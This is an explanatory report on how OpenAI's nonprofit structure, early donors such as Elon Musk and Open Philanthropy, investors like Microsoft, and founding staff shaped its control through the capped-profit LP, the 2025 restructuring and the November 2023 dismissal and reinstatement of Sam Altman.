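# Influence of early donors and staff on nonprofit AI organisations that become commercial

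## How does a nonprofit AI organisation work, and who controls it?

Some organisations that now sell artificial intelligence started as charities. The best known is OpenAI, the San Francisco developer of the chatbot ChatGPT. It was founded in December 2015 as a nonprofit corporation, which has a board but no owners and must use its assets for a stated purpose. Donors gave it money and researchers came to work for it on that understanding. Gifts from 2016 to 2020 totalled about $133.2 million, according to OpenAI (2025), in a motion against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor. In June 2026, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (O'Brien, 2026) put the value of the business that grew out of the charity at $852 billion.

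Nobody owned the charity, so nobody had shares to sell, and its donors had given their money away. Legally, the board of directors decided that the charity would create a business, who could invest in that business, and what the charity would keep. How much say anyone else had depended on documents that most donors and employees probably never read.

### A corporation without owners

OpenAI's founding documents are public because charities operating in California must register with the state. Its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) includes its certificate of incorporation (the document that creates a corporation under Delaware law) and its first bylaws (the internal rules). Under the certificate, the corporation has no capital stock, so it has no shareholders to elect directors or collect dividends. No part of its income or assets may ever benefit a director, an officer or any other private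 person. If the corporation dissolves, any assets left after paying its debts go to another tax-exempt organisation or to a government. An ordinary company is guided by its owners' wishes, but this corporation is guided by a purpose clause, a few sentences on what it is for.

The ban on private benefit still allows a charity to pay salaries, and OpenAI's bylaws only require the board to find its top executives' pay "just and reasonable". A charity can also do business with a director's company if the directors without an interest in the deal approve it after full disclosure, or if the deal is fair. The certificate also does not prohibit owning a business. If a charity holds a stake in a company and that company pays its outside investors, the charity itself has not distributed anything to insiders, and most of OpenAI's later history relied on this distinction.

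Under the bylaws of January 2016, only the corporation's "members" could elect directors or amend the bylaws, and they could remove a director with or without cause. The members were the directors themselves, who became members on joining the board and stopped being members on leaving it. The certificate, however, has a clause under which the corporation has no members. Either way, the board chooses its own successors. The directors could also change the rules that bound them. The 2016 bylaws capped the board at seven people, and by March 2019 it had eight.

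### What donors and employees can do about it

By default, donors and staff have almost no control over a nonprofit AI organisation. Donors to a charity like OpenAI get a tax deduction but no vote. OpenAI's bylaws gave the corporation "complete control and discretion" over every contribution unless the board resolved otherwise in a particular case. The bylaws mention employees only in passing: directors may rely on their reports, the corporation may cover their legal costs, and they may not sit on the audit committee. Even the officers served "at the pleasure of the Board", subject to their contracts.

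Donors and staff can get more than the default, but they have to get it in writing. A board seat is the most valuable thing they can get, though it is easy to lose. The 2017 registration form lists Musk, Sam Altman (now OpenAI's chief executive) and Chris Clark as directors. It does not list Greg Brockman or Ilya Sutskever, the other two co-founders, so being a founder did not guarantee a vote. Musk's board membership ended when he resigned in February 2018. Some nonprofits give a vote to members who are not directors, and could in principle give one to donors or staff, but OpenAI's bylaws had no such class. A donor can also negotiate a gift agreement, which names a purpose for the money before it is given. An employee can take shares in a subsidiary if the charity has one, though these may be worth a great deal of money without conferring any control.

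Some early gifts to OpenAI went through a fiscal sponsor, which later mattered in court. A fiscal sponsor is an existing charity that receives gifts for a project that doesn't have its own tax-exempt status. In exchange for an immediate tax benefit, the donor gives up control over how the sponsor uses the money. OpenAI's sponsor was YC.org, a charity linked to the start-up investor Y Combinator, until the tax authorities recognised OpenAI's own exemption in November 2016.

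A donor-advised fund (DAF) works similarly. The donor pays into an account at a sponsoring charity and takes the tax deduction immediately. The charity then owns the money, and the donor may only advise on where it goes. In practice, donors can have more control than the law gives them. Musk gave by both routes, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers (2026), in *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, noted that nobody in the case could identify a time when an intermediary had failed to pass on his money as directed.

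A charity has no shareholders to hold its directors to account, so American states give that job to the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer. California's has "primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts" and must also protect the assets of charitable corporations, according to the California Attorney General's *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG* (2025), a memorandum of understanding. OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters. *An Open Letter*, sent to both by opponents of an earlier restructuring plan, calls them OpenAI's "primary regulators" and describes the public as the beneficiary whose interests they protect.

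Routine supervision does not look very strict, at least judging by that 2017 form. California requires charities to register within thirty days of first receiving assets. OpenAI reported first receiving assets on 7 January 2016, but the attorney general's stamp on the form is dated 28 August 2017.

### From charity to capped-profit company, 2015–2019

OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware on 8 December 2015. The founders announced that donors had "committed $1 billion", and about 13 per cent of that had arrived by the end of 2020. In OpenAI's 2017 form, they described research "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". That same year, according to Judge Gonzalez Rogers, they were coming to believe that donations would never pay for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work.

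On 11 March 2019, the nonprofit OpenAI announced a subsidiary, OpenAI LP, which it called a "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). Investors and employees could hold stakes in it, but the return on each stake was capped. First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and any returns above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the LP. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the LP at any one time, and only directors without one could vote on decisions where investors' interests and the nonprofit's mission might conflict.

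Investors and employees also signed agreements that put the mission before their returns. Four years later, the company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), an OpenAI-related company, still opened with the same principle and a warning to members that the company might never make a profit.

Once the LP existed, OpenAI moved "substantially all" of the intellectual property that the nonprofit had developed, and all of its employees, to the for-profit side. Judge Gonzalez Rogers took this from the testimony of OpenAI's corporate witness. In its March 2019 announcement, OpenAI had put only "most of our staff" at the LP, so the rest presumably followed. Under the 2016 bylaws, the members, who were the directors, had the right to vote on a transfer of substantially all the assets. Donors had no vote, and neither did the employees who were changing employer.

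The tax returns give an idea of what stayed in the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2020, the nonprofit's annual return, reports that total assets fell from $31.0 million to $21.4 million over the year. OpenAI's *Form 990* for 2023 reports $22.7 million at the end of a year in which Microsoft had agreed to put $10 billion into the subsidiary. The nonprofit still controlled the LP and had a claim on its profits beyond the caps, and those totals cannot include either at anything close to market value. But the claim on profits was distant because, according to OpenAI's testimony, the LP's profit cap was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in the residual returns only after that.

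### "Open source" becomes "distribute"

About a year after the LP's creation, OpenAI changed the purpose clause. OpenAI set out both versions in its 2025 motion:

| | December 2015 | April 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Specific purpose | To fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence" | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" |
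| What happens to the technology | OpenAI is to "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable" | OpenAI is to "seek to distribute it for the public benefit when applicable" |

Open-sourcing a technology means publishing it so that anyone can use and modify it. The 2015 wording was not a firm promise to do that, because "seek to" and "when applicable" already left the board to judge when openness applied. Still, "distribute" is a much weaker commitment, since a company can distribute technology by selling access to a model while keeping the model itself secret, which is not open source.

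The change of purpose in the other row may matter more. Outsiders could check whether OpenAI was doing the activity it gave as its purpose in 2015. In 2020 the purpose was an outcome for all of humanity, and a board can present almost any commercial plan as a means to that.

The new wording also came after the practice it described. In July 2019, OpenAI had given Microsoft an exclusive one-year licence to sell one of its models, which could not be open source during that year. Under the 2016 bylaws, amendments to the certificate were put to a vote of the members, who were the directors. Musk had left the board two years before the change and had no vote on it, though he kept paying for OpenAI's office space until September 2020.

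### Microsoft's money and the 2025 restructuring

Microsoft's first investment was about seven and a half times everything that OpenAI's donors gave in five years. These are the main agreements, with the figures from Judge Gonzalez Rogers:

| Date | Investment | Ceiling on Microsoft's return | Ceiling as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion | 20 |
| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion | 6 |
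| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion, rising 20 per cent a year from January 2025 | 6 at the start |

The return multiples came down, as OpenAI had predicted in 2019, but the sums invested rose much faster, and investors became more interested in the structure as they did. In February 2022 Altman shared a plan with Microsoft to restructure OpenAI, partly to remove the nonprofit from "formal control". Nothing came of it at the time. A similar plan became public in 2024, this time to turn the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and separate it from the charity.

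A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company, with shares and investors, whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public benefit. Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) describes it as a fairly new structure that *lets* a company put other goals ahead of profit, while OpenAI's *Our structure* describes a PBC as *required* to advance its mission. Directors have a real duty to the public benefit but wide discretion in how they balance it against returns, so the arrangement is looser than the one in the 2019 papers, which put the mission first. (California law also uses "public benefit corporation" as a name for ordinary charities.) OpenAI pointed out in May 2025 that two of its rivals, Anthropic and xAI, had chosen the same form.

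In the same announcement, OpenAI dropped the idea of separating the two bodies, after talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general. On 28 October 2025 the board's chair announced in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) that the restructuring was complete. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. At closing the Foundation held 26 per cent of the company, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held 47 per cent. The restructuring removed the profit caps, and all shareholders now hold ordinary stock.

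The OpenAI Foundation controls the PBC, although it holds only 26 per cent of it, because it alone has special voting rights to appoint every director and replace any of them at any time. Control therefore rests, as it did in 2016, with a board that picks its own successors. OpenAI lists eight Foundation directors, of whom only two, Altman and the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, were on the board that created the LP in 2019.

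Seven of the eight also took seats on the PBC's board, though one of the seven was due to give up the company seat within a year. Almost all the people who are supposed to hold the company to its mission therefore also direct it, so O'Brien was fair to write that OpenAI remains "technically" under nonprofit control.

On 8 June 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had confidentially filed for an initial public offering (IPO), a first sale of shares on the stock market. It has not listed yet. In September Altman ruled out listing in 2026, calling it an "ill-advised moment" because of public concern about AI safety (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Brockman, now OpenAI's president, said in November that the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*).

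EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that OpenAI is trying to raise up to $20 billion privately before going public, at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI lowered both targets after investors showed less interest than it had hoped. Unless the terms change before a listing, people who buy the shares will have no say in appointing the company's directors, though the Foundation is not the only one with the right to dismiss a director.

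## What influence did OpenAI's early donors have, and how did they lose it?

Donating to OpenAI did not give donors a vote, but one of them came close to getting control of the project. Donors could sit on the board or privately advise the founders, who listened to them. Those who paid in instalments could withhold the next payment or threaten to. Famous donors could also lend the charity their reputation and later withdraw it. Musk tried all of these methods. Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grant-maker that funded work on risks from AI, relied mainly on a board seat.

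### Who gave what

The $1 billion in OpenAI's launch announcement was Musk's number. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024). Musk emailed that they needed a much bigger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless", and offered to cover whatever other donors did not provide. Whether such an offer binds anyone is a separate legal question. In practice OpenAI received about $133.2 million from 2016 to 2020, and two donors supplied roughly half of it:

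| Source | Amount | Compared with all donations, 2016–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk | about $38 million | 29 per cent |
| Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant, if paid on schedule | $30 million | 23 per cent |
| All other donors | about $65 million | 49 per cent |
| Microsoft's first investment, July 2019 | $1 billion | 7.5 times |

According to Judge Gonzalez Rogers's order, $12.7 million of Musk's $38 million was rent for OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020. The other $25.3 million is about five payments at his rate of $5 million a quarter, which fits the Courthouse News report that the quarterly payments lasted about a year. PBS dates the whole $38 million to between December 2015 and May 2017. Those dates may be right for the quarterly gifts, but the rent continued until 2020.

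Musk's donations are better put at about $38 million than at the $44 million sometimes given in press accounts. Neither side disputed the lower figure in the judge's order, and Musk later gave it under oath. Musk's side used the higher figure in its 2024 court filings, and it is consistent with OpenAI's statement in March 2024 that he had given "less than $45M". He also gave four Teslas, but their value does not explain the $6 million difference. In 2023 he claimed on X to have donated $100 million, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). On the witness stand he said that he had also contributed his ideas and reputation, and that without him OpenAI "would not exist".

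The 29 per cent is a five-year average and understates how much OpenAI depended on Musk when he fell out with the other founders. According to Brockman's notes of a meeting in November 2017, Musk complained that he had not expected to provide 70 per cent of the cash contributions. If that figure was even roughly right, he had far more leverage in 2017 than at any time afterwards.

### The fight over control, 2017–2018

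In July 2017, Sutskever emailed Musk and Brockman a plan for staying competitive (reproduced in OpenAI's *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, 2024). He wanted to expand from 600 graphics processors, the chips that train AI models, to 5,000 as soon as possible. He estimated this would cost up to $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million to run it over the next year, in total nearly as much as Musk was giving annually. He expected hardware costs to grow exponentially, perhaps to several billion dollars. By November, the founders estimated they would need up to $150 million for 2018 alone, more than all their donors would give in five years.

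At first nobody disagreed about the remedy. After a meeting on 13 July, Brockman reported that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. A week later Brockman proposed that in 2018 they add a for-profit business to do research and build hardware. On 11 August, OpenAI's software beat top professional players at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that it was time for "the next step".

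The disagreement was over who would control the new company. Musk wanted between 50 and 60 per cent of the shares, according to a message from Shivon Zilis, who worked for him and was his go-between with OpenAI. He also wanted to be chief executive. On 13 September he proposed a board on which his investment round would appoint four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats between them. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" but that this would change quickly as other investors and independent directors joined. If the board grew to sixteen, his four directors would make up a quarter of it, which he called his minimum. Two days later, his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. for the purpose.

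The founders came close to accepting. Then on 20 September, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake. They said the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control" over AGI, and they no longer trusted him to give up that control. Among other questions, they asked Altman why he cared so much about the title of chief executive. Musk replied nine minutes later that this was "the final straw" and that the deal they had been discussing was no longer available. He said they could leave and start something themselves or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would not fund OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay.

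By then Musk had already stopped the quarterly payments. In an email that came up at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, Birchall says a payment was ready when he learned that funding would be "on pause" until the founders "came to terms on the right path". Reporters from The Verge described the email in a live blog, reposted at thevergetoday.pages.dev, and placed the pause during the talks about a for-profit. So Musk seems to have withheld the money first while negotiating for a company he would control, and later to get a commitment to the nonprofit.

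Musk's pause in funding in 2017 did not force an agreement, because his threat could work only if nobody else was willing to pay. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and another OpenAI donor, covered salaries and operations in the meantime. Musk testified that, as far as he knew, OpenAI had never been unable to pay a critical expense because of him.

Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and Brockman told Zilis that he would like to continue with it, but neither gave the firm commitment Musk had asked for. According to OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), Zilis explained in early October that by a firm commitment Musk meant two more board seats for himself, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for a set period, and an agreement not to recruit colleagues away. Brockman and Sutskever never signed. Brockman's private notes from that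 November, which became important evidence in the lawsuit, show that the two still preferred a for-profit.

Musk also proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla", his electric car company, "as its cash cow", a phrase from an email he forwarded with approval. OpenAI says this would have given it a billion-dollar budget immediately, but that its researchers did not want to work at Tesla. It would also have put the research inside a company with a duty to its own shareholders. Sutskever and Brockman had already raised that objection in September to Tesla buying a chip company on OpenAI's behalf.

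In January 2018 the founders considered raising $10 billion through an initial coin offering, the sale of a new cryptocurrency to the public. According to OpenAI, Musk agreed at first and then withdrew his support. On 31 January he told the founders that OpenAI was heading for "certain failure" against Google. He wrote that unless they fixed things, his engagement would drop to near zero and he would "publicly reduce" his association with them. His quarterly gifts had already stopped, so his public association with OpenAI was most of the support he could still withdraw.

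Brockman answered the same evening that they should "try our best to remain a non-profit", because the moral high ground was their biggest tool. Musk resigned from the board on 20 February. He agreed to keep donating and advising, and at a farewell meeting he told the staff that they should pursue the path they saw to raising billions a year.

### What did Musk want?

OpenAI says Musk demanded majority ownership and full control, told the founders he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, and surprised them by talking about his children controlling AGI. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports Altman's testimony that the co-founders felt no single person should control the technology.

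Musk says he was protecting a charity. He testified that he gave purely for a charitable purpose and that Altman had assured him OpenAI would not convert, according to Quartz (2026). He did not deny wanting a large stake in the proposed company. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that he thought his equity should reflect that he was the biggest financial backer. But he told the jury that his majority would have shrunk quickly as investors joined, and that the other founders went back on the agreement because they wanted as many shares as possible for themselves.

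The 2017 emails give some support to both sides. In their 20 September message, Sutskever and Brockman conceded that the prospect of a financial return had been driving their decisions, which is close to what Musk accused them of. Musk also wrote, well before any lawsuit, that his control would be temporary.

Musk's own rules made it hard to guarantee that the board would grow and he would lose his majority. Under the proposal, a new director could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed, so any two could block an appointment. Musk's side would have started with four directors, so he could have lost his majority only if his own appointees allowed the board to grow. He may well have intended to let this happen, but Sutskever and Brockman were right that the structure did not require him to.

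In the summer of 2017 everyone, including Musk, was willing to move OpenAI's main work into a company. According to notes of a September call, he said that the nonprofit should continue "in some form". He became its defender after he failed to get control of the proposed company, although the assurances he then received were still real. The dispute is therefore hard to read as a defence of the nonprofit form against people who wanted to abandon it.

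### Influence after leaving the board

Musk kept paying OpenAI's rent for two and a half years after he resigned, just under $10 million in all, and had access in return. In an email that surfaced at the trial, he told the video game executive Gabe Newell that he still gave OpenAI some money and heard from Altman every few weeks, but did not spend time there.

Musk also had a trusted associate, Zilis, on OpenAI's board for a time. By OpenAI's account, she helped it "navigate Elon's moods" until he was preparing to launch his own AI company, xAI, which he founded in 2023. Her seat gave him a channel to the board, but as a director she owed her duties to the charity, and nothing in the bylaws let Musk instruct her.

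The other founders listened to Elon Musk when his advice matched what they already wanted. When he told them in December 2018 that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it", they were already looking for investors. By March 2018, a few weeks after Musk resigned, Altman had told Microsoft about plans for a new commercial venture. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, replied, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" He could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that it could become a closed, profit-making one.

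Altman sent Musk a draft term sheet for OpenAI LP in August 2018 and a draft of the public announcement in March 2019, so Musk, at least, had a chance to learn of the plan before it became public. Musk did not reply to either at the time. After the press reported the news, he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. He later testified that he had not read the term sheet's fine print. Birchall, who apparently looked more closely at a term sheet for the for-profit, called it "pretty plain vanilla" and asked Zilis whether Altman had offered Musk a board seat, or would.

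But Altman sent Musk incomplete information. Judge Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told him the details of the profit cap, or told him that substantially all of the nonprofit's assets had moved to the company. A director would have been entitled to ask about both, but Musk could rely only on what Altman chose to send.

In 2020 Musk told Altman that the Microsoft deal made OpenAI look hypocritical and that the company should "at least change the name". Altman reassured him that OpenAI was keeping to its mission, and it did not change its name. Musk made his last rent payment on 14 September 2020, and the same month he wrote publicly that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI.

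### Open Philanthropy's board seat

Open Philanthropy gave less than Musk but negotiated its influence at the start. In March 2017 it granted OpenAI $30 million, paid over three years at $10 million a year. Its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) stresses that the grant was not an investment and brought no equity.

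OpenAI had originally approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research. Open Philanthropy responded with this larger proposal, and wrote that the case for it "hinges" on the partnership more than on what the money would buy. It thought only OpenAI and DeepMind were explicitly working towards very powerful AI while also doing leading research with top people. It expected OpenAI to be extraordinarily important if such AI arrived within about twenty years, and wanted to be close enough to influence how OpenAI handled safety. It had also disagreed with OpenAI's early emphasis on distributing AI as widely as possible, because it thought some breakthroughs might need to stay secret to prevent accidents or misuse.

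Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and to argue for alignment research (work on getting AI systems to do what their makers intend), analysis of future policy problems, and high-quality basic research. Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it on technical matters and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

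The grant drew criticism at once. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, the blogger Benjamin Hoffman (2017) argued that OpenAI was mainly getting an endorsement, and that the sum was nominal from its point of view. By his count, the grant was bigger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He had a point about the endorsement, but $30 million looks nominal only as a share of the announced $1 billion, which is 3 per cent. It was 23 per cent of the money that actually arrived, so OpenAI probably needed the cash more than an outsider in 2017 could have known.

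Open Philanthropy planned to review whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. That was the right test, but there is little public evidence of what the board seat achieved. People close to the grant have said that Karnofsky got OpenAI's leaders to spend more time on safety and governance, but that they could not share details. Their claim is plausible but almost impossible to check. Karnofsky was a director when OpenAI created its for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and when it dropped "open source" from its purpose clause in 2020. He did not stop either change, though he may have supported both.

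Karnofsky left the board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest, according to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*. Daniela Amodei, now his wife, was by then helping to start Anthropic, a competitor. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that September. Loeber infers that Karnofsky picked her to take his seat. That may be true, but the grant page mentions no right to name a successor, and the choice belonged to the board.

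Toner stayed on the board until late 2023, when she resigned after she and other directors had briefly removed Altman as chief executive (Hetzner, 2024). A former employee of Open Philanthropy was therefore still voting on who ran OpenAI more than four years after the last scheduled instalment of its grant. Musk's donations gave him no comparable influence after he gave up his seat. But Toner had no duty as a director to represent Open Philanthropy, and the grant did not entitle it to replace her when she left.

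### When investors replaced donors

In his January 2018 email to Musk, Brockman wrote that the people the founders had spoken to about fundraising had some appetite for making donations and a "very large appetite" for making investments. The potential donors and investors were often the same people. A wealthy person who believed in OpenAI could give it money and get nothing back, or wait until it formed a company and buy a stake in that.

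Reid Hoffman's donations kept OpenAI running when Musk stopped paying. In March 2019, while Hoffman was on the nonprofit's board, OpenAI named his charitable foundation as one of the first investors in the LP. The other investor it named was Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm. According to Fortune (2026), Khosla's investment was twice as large as any initial investment the firm had made before.

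OpenAI says it offered Musk equity several times and that he declined. In October 2022, Altman told him by text that the offer made when OpenAI LP was created was still open. Accepting would have given Musk a share of the profits but no say in choosing the board. A donor who became an investor still needed a board seat or a contract to influence OpenAI's decisions.

Microsoft's 2019 agreement with the nonprofit and the LP made it their exclusive supplier of cloud computing and a licensee. By contrast, when a lawyer asked Musk at the trial whether he had arranged for anyone to set terms and conditions for his donations, he said no and pointed to the founding charter.

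Donors who paid in instalments had power because they could threaten to stop. New capital ended it by making their payments small relative to the budget. By 2020, Musk's rent payments came to about $3 million a year, while OpenAI had a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. His endorsement had also become easier to replace. OpenAI signed the Microsoft deal seventeen months after he left, and Altman testified that his departure had even lifted morale among employees who disliked his "hardcore" approach.

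Board seats still carried influence after investors arrived because the nonprofit kept control of the company, but that influence lasted only while the person stayed on the board. Musk left the board before OpenAI LP existed, and Karnofsky stayed for more than two years after it was created.

Public criticism also still had some influence. In October 2020, a month after Musk complained that Microsoft had captured OpenAI, Microsoft executives discussed not wanting "to get caught up in something". Satya Nadella, the chief executive, said they needed to think through Musk's view of a closed OpenAI. Microsoft still made its second investment in March 2021.

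## What influence do founding researchers and employees have?

OpenAI's researchers were harder to replace than its donors, who lost their leverage when investors offered far more money. After the board dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, and the board reinstated him within five days. Individual employees had much less power. Until May 2024, those who left risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company.

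### Votes, skills, shares and speech

Founders and staff have four main ways to influence a nonprofit AI organisation. A founder with a board seat can vote, people with rare skills can threaten to leave, employees may own part of the business if there is one, and any of them can raise concerns publicly.

Founders tend to lose their board votes as money comes in. In March 2019, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever all sat on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Of the three, only Altman is on it now. OpenAI's rules made this more likely, because only a minority of directors could hold a stake in OpenAI LP, and a researcher on the board who took equity filled one of those places.

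Researchers had power from the beginning because their skills were scarce. Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025), in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, credit OpenAI's nonprofit status with helping it to hire top researchers, including Sutskever, who came from Google. The mission was not the only attraction, since the charity paid him about $1.9 million in 2016. Commercial success makes a collective threat to leave much more serious, because investors have then paid for a business that depends on its staff. It probably makes one person's threat to leave less serious, because a company with thousands of employees can survive losing almost anyone, and computing power becomes at least as hard to obtain as talent.

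Shares have made many employees rich without giving them control. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee who testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit, confirmed that his stake was worth more than $10 million, according to The American Bazaar (2026). The American Bazaar also reports that Sutskever valued his at about $7 billion. That is more than fifty times what all donors gave OpenAI in its first five years. Brockman's is worth $30 billion, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which summarises a Business Insider article. None of these stakes lets its holder vote on the company's directors, because the OpenAI Foundation alone appoints them. Equity does give employees more to lose if the company's value falls, but it can also make them rich enough to quit on principle if they can sell.

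Employees who speak publicly reach more people as their company becomes famous. An unhappy researcher at a small charity in 2016 would have struggled to interest a newspaper, but by 2024 the resignation of an OpenAI safety researcher was international news. The company also had more secrets by then, and stricter contracts to protect them.

### How Sutskever's vote became decisive

Sutskever had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before it happened. In an October 2025 deposition, reproduced in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he said he had been waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Until then the idea did not seem feasible.

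OpenAI's board began 2023 with nine members, but Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd, a former congressman, left during the year. The remaining six were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three directors who did not work at OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever and those three now had four of the six votes, whereas they would have been one vote short of a majority on the nine-member board. One of the directors who left was a donor and another was a donor's associate, so the donors' reduced presence on the board helped make a founding researcher's vote decisive.

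Much of the evidence came from another senior employee, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. In September 2022 she had written a list of complaints about Altman's management and apparently shared it with him. One complaint was that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). Murati later gave Sutskever screenshots, and he put together a 52-page memo at the outside directors' request. He began it by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Sutskever sent the memo only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, in a disappearing email. He testified that Altman would have found a way to make the discussions disappear if he had learned of them.

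The memo had a serious weakness because Sutskever had relied on Murati for most or all of the screenshots and several of the stories, and had not checked them with the people involved. One accusation, about Altman's departure from Y Combinator, was something Murati had heard from another executive. Sutskever never asked that executive about it. He said in the deposition that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge" in such matters, but that he had not learned facts that changed his view.

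Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, report Toner's testimony that Altman's dismissal had no single cause. She described a pattern involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight by the board. But she also said that Sutskever's approach was a starting point for the decision, and that his and Murati's concerns had materially advanced the board's own. Two of the most senior employees had therefore helped to get Altman dismissed before the staff letter that brought him back.

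### Five days in November 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November | Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley sign a document dismissing Altman and making Murati interim chief executive |
| 17 November | The board announces the dismissal and removes Brockman as a director. Brockman and three senior researchers resign |
| 18 November | Altman's allies and investors press for his return. The directors hold brief talks about merging with Anthropic, probably on this day |
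| 19 November | Negotiations fail, and the board picks Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch, to replace Murati |
| 20 November | Microsoft offers jobs to Altman, Brockman and the rest of the staff. Most employees, including Sutskever, sign a letter threatening to go |
| 21–22 November | The directors agree to reinstate Altman, and most of them leave the board |

The directors voted four to nil to dismiss OpenAI's chief executive, and they had the right to do so. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid to testify, told the jury that a nonprofit board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing its mission, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). But the directors lacked the support of OpenAI's employees. Sutskever, the only one of the four who worked there, had badly misjudged his colleagues. He testified that he had not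 expected them "to feel strongly either way".

The board told the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Murati could have told the staff more, but by Toner's account she showed no interest in telling her team that her own complaints had contributed to the decision. Murati had wanted the board to make its decision look legitimate before she would stay on as interim chief executive, but Toner thought only Murati could do that, and said "she didn't realize that she was the wind". In response, Murati testified that the board had not followed a trustworthy or transparent process (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*). Both complaints have some merit. Sutskever himself called the process rushed and the board inexperienced.

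Altman's side was much better at talking to employees. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning staff to say there had been "an evil coup". Hundreds of employees posted hearts or the line "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on social media.

Within 24 hours of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft had done the legal work for a new subsidiary that could hire him, Brockman and a large part of OpenAI's staff, at an estimated cost of nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. Satya Nadella testified that he was worried employees would leave en masse. Courthouse News reports that he also wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or xAI. Microsoft already had a licence to OpenAI's technology, so researchers who moved there could probably have resumed much of their work, which few other employers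 could have offered.

In testimony quoted by California Insider, Toner said that Microsoft's offer "significantly increased the credibility" of the employees' threat to leave and so gave Altman more leverage to demand his job back. The staff's power in those five days therefore depended partly on an investor. Without a rich company ready to hire everyone at once, the employees would have had to find hundreds of separate jobs, and the board might have waited them out.

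By Field's count, more than 750 people eventually signed the letter, out of a workforce of about 770. The often-quoted figure of 745 is 97 per cent of that workforce. Feldman and colleagues use 91 per cent, or about 700 people, which seems to be an earlier count, as the number kept rising that day. The signatories accused the directors of undermining the company and its mission. They said they might join Altman at Microsoft unless every director resigned, Altman and Brockman came back and the board appointed new independent directors. Murati's name was first on the list.

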